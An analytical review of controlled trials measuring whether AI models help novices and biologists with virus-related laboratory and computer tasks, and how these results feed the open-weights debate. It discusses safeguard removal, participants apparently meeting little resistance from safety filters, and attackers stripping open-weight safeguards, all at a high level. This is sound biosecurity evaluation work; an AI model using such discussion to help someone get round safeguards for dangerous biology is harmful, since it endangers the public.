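The participants had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They received no laboratory training except in safety. Active Site told them what to produce but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

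After a warm-up with pipettes, participants could attempt three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers had registered success at all three in advance as the primary endpoint, the trial's main test. A fifth task, measuring RNA, didn't count towards it. Participants did the tasks separately, with supplied materials. Even those who succeeded at all three had not obtained supplies, set up a laboratory or carried one project through from start to finish.

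The 76 people in the control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but not post on them. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI-written summaries in search results. Four of the 76 said they had occasionally used AI anyway, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available to them two weeks before the end of the trial. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the groups separated.

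The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Running without them does not remove a model's trained refusals, but the tasks were harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse. None of the models had open weights, so the trial is relevant to open release mainly as an indication of what downloadable models might offer some months later.

Participants knew which group they were in, but almost nobody else did. An independent statistician assigned the groups, participants used pseudonyms, and Active Site mixed the two groups' samples before scoring them. After registering the trial, the researchers changed some details, including the statistical test and the threshold for success at producing the virus. They made these changes before learning who had used models, so they could not have chosen them to favour a result. The Frontier Model Forum,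 an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Four finishers against five

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.752 |
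| Producing the virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 0.192 |
| Using pipettes (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 0.290 |

The P-values are one-sided, so they test only whether models helped. On the primary endpoint, the 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the model group. As a ratio, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from model access cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters to more than doubling it.

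Five people in the control group finished, so the model group would have needed 13 finishers for the difference to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculated that if models doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would detect the effect about 36% of the time. With Fisher's exact test, which they ended up using, the chance is closer to 25%.

The researchers had planned for much more statistical power than the trial had. From pilot work, they expected 19% of the control group and 40% of the model group to finish. They expected 53% of the control group to succeed at growing cells, and 55% did, although they later describe that rate as much higher than anticipated. But they also expected 59% to assemble the DNA and 42% to produce the virus, and only 18% and 12% did.

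The endpoint result depended on a few people. Participants had to succeed with the cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who produced the virus and also assembled the DNA met the endpoint. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without, but only four of the 14 also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine.

Models seem to have helped most with growing cells. Model users' success rate on that task was 14 percentage points higher than the control group's, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance in the full comparison. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of model users succeeded, compared with 63% of the control group (P = 0.025). Averaged over the whole trial, model users also succeeded about six days sooner.

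The p-value of 0.025 calls for caution. Leaving out people who missed sessions weakens the protection of random assignment, because they may have missed them for reasons connected with their group. The researchers also did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that each task tests a distinct skill. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the four secondary outcomes would give 0.0125, which the result does not meet. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05.

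### What a factor of 1.4 means

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of some benefit.

If 10% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that about 14% could do it with an AI model, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. A fivefold or tenfold effect is therefore very unlikely for these novices and these models, but a slight hindrance, no effect and a doubling all remain plausible. The analysis leaves a probability of about 2.5% for an effect above the interval's upper limit, though that figure depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

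The factor of 1.4 is for one task, and an attacker would have to complete several. Three independent gains of that size would multiply to about 2.9, but the same analysis gives a lower estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both published intervals are correct, but Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the one for the core tasks, while the paper's abstract gives the one for a typical task.

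### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known: 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would finish. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The forecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, though the samples were too small to say much about which kind of expertise helps.

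Whether the trial refuted these forecasts depends on how one measures uplift. The median forecasts imply a gain of 15 percentage points, well above the trial's upper limit of 6.9, but also a ratio of about 2.3, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish with a model, but they may have been close on the factor by which models help.

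Sixty-five of them answered a second survey after learning the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. If 25% of people with newer models finished in a repeat of the trial, compared with 5% of people without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. They expected 7% of the model group to finish in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030.

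### Missing skill or bad advice

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, some people took the null result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, better advice from newer models would change little, but if they failed because the advice was wrong, newer models may already help more.

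Some of the evidence suggests that participants were limited by their hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them. During the trial, model users also became less confident that models were helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that models would have helped. But many participants did not use the models fully. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of a failing experiment.

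In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues counted 56 model users as having requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, so bench skill at first seemed to be the obstacle here too. Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, then reviewed the notebooks and chat transcripts and found that many of the 56 had requested several wrong pieces of DNA along with the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 model users worked with the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

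Bad advice was therefore much of the problem but not all of it, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The SecureBio and RAND team report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat trial, though it doesn't measure that uplift.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the control group, who had neither a teacher nor a model, managed to grow cells. Their success suggests that laboratory work is a weaker barrier than many assumed,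 but it isn't evidence that models lower that barrier.

### Reassurance and concern

In a reassuring post for METR, Righetti wrote that the trial suggests the risk is lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. The laboratory threshold in his earlier calculation was an additional 10% of graduates, and the upper end of the trial's interval for the extra share of finishers is 6.9%. The comparison is rough because the participants were mostly undergraduates with only eight weeks to learn, but the result counts against the claim that mid-2025 models had already crossed that threshold.

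The trial could easily have missed an increase of two percentage points, and a gain that small could still matter. It would amount to 400,000 of Righetti's 20 million graduates, although most of them have no wish to harm anyone and no access to a laboratory.

The more worrying reading starts from the consistent direction of the smaller results. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided them. But the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task counts as failing every step in it, so a few keen participants can put one group ahead on every step. Marcus's coin-toss argument about OpenAI's five tasks had the same weakness. The model group also led on three of the four partial milestones registered in advance, but none of the four differences was significant.

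The pooled estimate is a better guide than a count of steps because it accounts for differences in participants' skill. By that estimate, a modest benefit is more likely than not. This is compatible with the reassuring reading, since models can help novices a little without giving them a virologist's expertise. The comparison of four finishers against five was the test the researchers had chosen in advance, so citing only the 21 steps is incomplete. Citing only that comparison is also incomplete, because it omits most of the evidence that models helped.

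The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to building a leading biology benchmark, and Righetti thought a shortage of people able to run later trials was a bigger obstacle than money. He valued the control group's result because experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do on their own. He also warned that a trial measures the model and its users together, so it may understate what a more practised user could achieve. He wanted developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to develop.

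### Are novices the wrong people to study?

In a forum post about the trial, one critic objected that uplift for novices is a late warning. The critic argued that experts should benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. By the time undergraduates can complete the core tasks with a model's help, people with some training may have had dangerous help for years. The critic also noted that past biological attackers often had scientific training. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, experts gained more than novices, but this is only weak support for the argument because the experts used a less restricted model.

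A commenter replied with rough arithmetic. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the chance, the United States has about 300 novices who would try but only 0.2 biology PhDs who would. Righetti's baseline estimates were that 20% of laboratory biology PhDs and 0.1% of the general public could make the virus. Multiplying these gives 0.3 capable attackers among novices and 0.04 among PhDs, so novices would account for most of the risk. But if PhDs were ten times as likely to try, they would account for more than half of it.

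The critic answered that expert uplift still comes earlier. For open weights, this is the stronger argument, because a warning has to come before release. But to estimate the total risk, researchers also need to know about novices and the people in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the 2026 review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and neither a trial of novices nor one of virologists would measure that directly.

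Experts are harder to study than novices. Their experience can range from a recent PhD to 20 years of laboratory work as a professor, so a few very experienced people could skew the result of a small trial. The critic proposed having each expert do one task with a model and a similar task without one, in random order, so that researchers could compare each person's two results. Righetti expected trials of expert teams to be much harder to run, partly because success at new research is difficult to define. Such trials have so far relied mostly on written work.

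The critic also pointed out that a real attacker would probably download an open-weight model and train it further on biology, which nobody in this trial did. To test that, researchers would have to assume what data, computing power and skill the attacker has, and the result would depend heavily on those assumptions.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

Two months before Active Site published its results, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported a pilot trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The three-day task was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Anyone who failed could try again.

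| | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and o1 (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the work at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 | 3 |

Chance alone would put the model group at least this far ahead about a quarter of the time on first attempts and about half the time on completion within two attempts. Since three of the five people in the control group completed the work, the difference could not have been significant even if everyone with the model had succeeded. The researchers write that one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, but their table and total show two.

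Staff helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers described the pilot as too small for a statistical conclusion, and its main value is in what they observed. While they were designing the study, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

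### How others described the trials

A forum review of uplift research from mid-2026 makes two claims about the Active Site trial that do not match the abstract. One is that models significantly improved performance at growing cells. This is true of participants who attended regularly and of the time taken, but not of the success rate among all participants. Hong and colleagues contributed to the confusion by writing in their discussion that models "did improve" performance, without repeating the qualification.

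The review also states that no group was able to complete all the core tasks, although nine people did. Perhaps its author meant that neither group as a whole succeeded, but a reader would conclude that novices cannot do this work at all. The author then argues from this trial and the Los Alamos pilot that any uplift for novices in the laboratory "is not large enough to be dangerous". Neither trial could show that, and the author acknowledges in the next paragraph that both lacked statistical power.

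Other retellings contain smaller mistakes. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, is balanced, but describes all 153 participants as undergraduates and applies the factor of 1.4 to step-by-step progress instead of success at a typical task. *Bio hazards*, a press article, calls the trial the first randomised one to measure uplift in a laboratory, although the Los Alamos researchers had already randomised their ten participants. Even Active Site reports that the model group was ahead on 16 of 17 steps, while its own researchers' paper gives the figure as 21 of 22.

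The Los Alamos pilot is easy to cite selectively because its three measures show gaps of different sizes. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), from the same blog, acknowledges that the study was too small for firm conclusions but calls its direction "suggestive". It cites only the first attempts, in which three people succeeded with the model and one succeeded without it. After second attempts, the groups differed by one person.

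## 2026: trials that found uplift and their place in the open-weights debate

In February 2026, eight days after the inconclusive laboratory trial with 153 novices came out, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) reported that models helped novices a great deal. The participants worked entirely on computers ("in silico"). Anthropic was also finding large gains when biologists used its models to write plans. People have begun to cite these results in arguments about open weights, although Anthropic tested only its own closed models and the models that Zhang and colleagues name are also closed.

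### Fifty-seven novices at computers

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered questions from six of the sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. They alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer coding tasks from the remaining two sets, each working either with or without models. People with models could consult several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

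Zhang and colleagues wrote in their abstract that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures are odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 raises the chance to about 18%. Zhang and colleagues reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with models were right about three and a half times as often. If accuracy without a model is 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% with one.

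An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in success rates more when a task is easier. For people who already get half the answers right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean getting 81% right, only 1.6 times as many. The laboratory trial's factor of 1.4 compares success rates, so setting it beside 4.16 is misleading, and the comparable figure is about 3.5.

The gain is still large and unlikely to be due to chance. People with models did better on seven of the eight sets, though they got most answers wrong.

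The exception was the longest task, a virology design problem with a limit of 13 hours, compared with 90 minutes for most questions. The internet-only group averaged 58% on it and the model group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models added nothing because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding and sorting published information, as the researchers behind the Llama 2 hackathon had argued in 2023. But only about 15 people did this task, and the instructions accidentally left out part of one question. Scale AI mentioned the exception in its public summary but also wrote that the largest gaps appeared on "longer, more complex tasks", which was not true of the longest one.

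### Experts and models working alone

Novices with models beat experts, who used the internet but no models, on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without models 5.1%.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Extra time alone was clearly not enough to bring novices to the experts' level, because the novices without models had it too. But it could easily explain the small gap between the 27.7% scored by novices with models and the experts' 22.2%. The scores support the claim that models brought novices roughly to the experts' level on these questions, but not that models made them better than experts.

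Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 25%, experts 33% and the best model on its own 49%. A novice who copied that model's answers would have scored nearly twice as high. Lack of practice does not fully explain the gap, because some participants had experience testing models. The trial may therefore understate what someone trying to misuse the same models could get by trusting them more.

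On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the novices with models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models work well together on open-ended problems. They also reported that a few participants had found the exam's questions posted in full online, which could be a simpler explanation.

### Did the safeguards fail?

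Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards", and concluded that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from notes that participants wrote after each task in response to general prompts that didn't ask about safeguards. A language model marked the notes that mentioned trouble with safety filters, so anyone who met a refusal but didn't write about it would count as having had no difficulty.

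The abstract and Scale AI's summary both describe this as participants having "reported" little difficulty. *From Protocol to Pipette*, the University of Virginia blog post, repeats the claim. The percentages in that part of the paper are also fractions of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the analysis probably counted some people more than once.

When the researchers gave the 13-hour virology task to four models working alone, two refused most or all of it.

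Measuring the effect of safeguards would require a third group that used the same models with the safeguards removed. Without that group, nobody can tell how much more help an unrestricted model would have given participants. That difference matters a great deal for open weights because it is part of what an attacker gains by downloading a model instead of using a closed one.

If the safeguards were that weak, the finding would support the Center for Democracy and Technology's 2024 argument that closed models are fragile too. But a critic could equally cite it as evidence that developers aren't ready to release capable models in any form.

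### Anthropic's trials with biologists

Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In its main series of trials, biologists with PhDs try to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus that is difficult to produce. Graders score each protocol and count how many of 18 possible critical failures it contains, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

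| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | 0.64, as read from a chart | 4.3 |

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic reported that the 10 people in the model group scored on average 1.97 times as high as the 11 in the control group. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, would be an important sign of growing capability. The ratio fell just short, but the groups were too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic gave no confidence interval. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the Opus 4.5 group's score as 0.61 instead of 0.668, without explaining the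 change alongside the new figure. If the control group's score stayed the same, the ratio would be 1.8.

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, saying the new figure better reflected the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol. People using the next model in the table, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have crossed the old threshold but is well above the new one. Anthropic changed the threshold before it published the Mythos result and had already called the old one highly conservative, so there is no sign that it made the change to clear this model. Still, a report that Mythos Preview missed the threshold is incomplete if it doesn't mention the change.

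### What the Mythos Preview figures compare

In the Mythos Preview trial, 12 people used a version of the model without safeguards and six used only the internet. Anthropic reported that the model group wrote significantly better protocols. It charted the average scores, but readers have taken different numbers from the chart. The forum review of uplift research from mid-2026 gives 0.64 for the model group and 0.37 for the control group, a factor of 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group, which would make the factor 2.4. For comparison, Anthropic included the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group, so the two readers may have taken their figures from different control groups.

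The forum review also gives the sample size as 33, which includes the Opus 4.6 group and five runs in which Mythos Preview worked without a person. The comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet involved 18 people, in groups of 12 and six. With groups that small, a difference has to be larger than about one standard deviation to be significant. A significant difference in such a small trial is likely to overestimate the effect, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

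The table also doesn't reliably show how fast models are improving. The Opus 4.6 group scored lower than the Opus 4.5 group, perhaps because it had one less day. Anthropic describes only the Mythos Preview group as using a version without safeguards, so some of the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview may be due to fewer refusals.

No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. Protocols the model wrote alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those written by biologists using it. As in Zhang and colleagues' study, the biologists added little to what the model could do alone.

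Two other exercises deserve less weight. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 20 molecular biologists with PhDs to write reports on novel biological work. Those with models scored about twice as high as those without, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In the second, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no internet-only group. Critics had faulted the Llama 2 hackathon for the same omission.

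Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which guards against overlooking risk that builds up gradually across models. If a new model were compared only with the last one, it could look harmless because the last one was nearly as capable.

Anthropic ran these trials on models it sells, so it has a commercial interest in the results. A reassuring result makes the models easier to release, while an alarming one supports the case for keeping capable models behind a company's safeguards, which is Anthropic's business model. The consultancy Deloitte designed the protocol trial and its scoring scheme, which reduces this concern, but outsiders can't repeat the trial without access to the same unrestricted models.

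### Why the results can all be right

| | Laboratory trial | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices | 57 novices | 18 biologists with PhDs |
| Work | Eight weeks of laboratory tasks | Questions and coding tasks | Writing a laboratory protocol |
| Models | Several from mid-2025 | Several from mid-2025 | One from 2026, without safeguards |
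| Measure of success | Finishing all the core tasks | Correct answers | Points on a scoring scheme |
| With models, compared with internet only | 5.2% against 6.6% | Over 17% against about 5% | Significantly better, but no complete protocol |

The two novice trials probably had different results because their tasks differed. A correct answer was enough in the on-screen trial, but novices in the laboratory trial also had to put it into practice. The age of the models does not explain the difference, since participants in both trials could use o3 and Claude Opus 4. *From Protocol to Pipette* summarizes the two trials as showing that "cognitive bottlenecks" to dangerous biology are falling faster than physical ones. That is a reasonable reading, although neither trial measured change over time.

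The measure of success matters just as much, because one that gives partial credit can detect an improvement even when nobody completes the whole task. If Anthropic had counted only complete protocols, as the laboratory trial counted only people who finished all the core tasks, every group would have scored zero. When the laboratory researchers pooled results from all the tasks instead, they estimated that a modest benefit was more likely than not.

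Partial credit is therefore useful as an early warning, but doubling the score does not necessarily double the chance of making a virus. Someone with a flawed protocol might still succeed, since they can spot a mistake in the laboratory and try again.

Each of these results is accurate but misleading when cited alone. Readers told only that four people with models finished the laboratory tasks, compared with five without, would conclude that models don't help, because they wouldn't know about the tasks on which models clearly do. If they saw only the figure of 4.16, or the doubled scores of Anthropic's biologists, they would think that a novice with a chatbot is close to making a weapon, because those results don't cover the physical work that comes after such tasks.

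The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, and that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also stated that it was difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold attackers back. The report came out in early February, before either of the novice trials, so it doesn't evaluate their findings.

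### Who has used the 2026 trials to argue about open weights

Zhang and colleagues ended by demanding that governments and developers either show that deployed models "do not meaningfully reduce the difficulty of dangerous biology" or strengthen the guardrails before making them widely accessible. They did not mention open weights there, but the demand would affect open-weight models most, because stronger guardrails help little when users can remove them. The trial gives some support for putting the burden of proof on developers, but nobody has shown how to meet the demand, so it could also rule out models that add no risk.

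The forum review applies the trials directly to open weights. It cites the 4.16 figure, the 1.97-fold gain and the Mythos Preview scores as evidence that models help people with biology. It adds that users can cheaply remove the safeguards of open-weight models, and that Meta and DeepSeek have published little about their own tests. It concludes that researchers should examine open-weight models more closely, a modest request that follows reasonably well from the evidence.

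The review omits two important points. It acknowledges that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but not that the 2026 results it relies on come from trials of closed models. It also describes the guardrails on leading models as mostly effective without mentioning Zhang and colleagues' finding that few participants seemed to have trouble with them. That finding is weaker than it looks, but it is relevant because it undercuts the review's contrast between well-protected closed models and unprotected open ones.

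Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published a week after the laboratory trial, reports that few people in either group finished and that models didn't significantly help. It omits the pooled estimate of a modest benefit. From the Opus 4.6 card, it cites the red-teaming exercise, in which experts probed the model, but not the controlled trial in which scores roughly doubled. The article also warns that developers can't take back what they have put online. That warning concerns specialised biological design tools, most of which are open source. These are easily confused with open-weight language models, but applying the warning to those models would stretch its meaning.

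None of these documents comes from a government, and there are too few of them to show how advocates or critics in general use the 2026 trials.

### What nobody has tested

None of these trials compared people using a current open-weight model with its safeguards removed to people using only the internet. Zhang and colleagues let participants use "a range of other models" besides the closed ones they name, but don't report separate results for participants who used an open-weight model. Anthropic tested only its own models. None of the trials tested a model that someone had trained further on biology.

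Companies that release open weights have published few human uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, which all release open-weight models. It also lists none for OpenAI, despite the 2024 GPT-4 study, so it probably covers only recent models, and it is now more than a year old.

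In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than before. MCNAIR reviewed the equivalent assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 and noted that the assessment rested mostly on the models' failures in exercises with human testers.

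Anthropic relies partly on filters, access controls and security against theft of the weights to keep the risk low. If an open-weight model reached the same level of capability, none of these safeguards would restrict its users.

*From Protocol to Pipette* describes another untested route, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and pays trained staff or an automated laboratory to carry it out. The novice would avoid much of the manual work that held back participants in the laboratory trial. The laboratory might also notice what the novice was ordering, so a realistic trial would need to include its checks.

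The most useful experiment still missing from this debate would have three groups: one with only the internet, one with a leading closed model and its safeguards, and one with the best open-weight model and no safeguards. Comparing the last two would show whether the open-weight model's missing safeguards outweigh its lower capability. Independent researchers could set up the open-weight group without a developer's permission.
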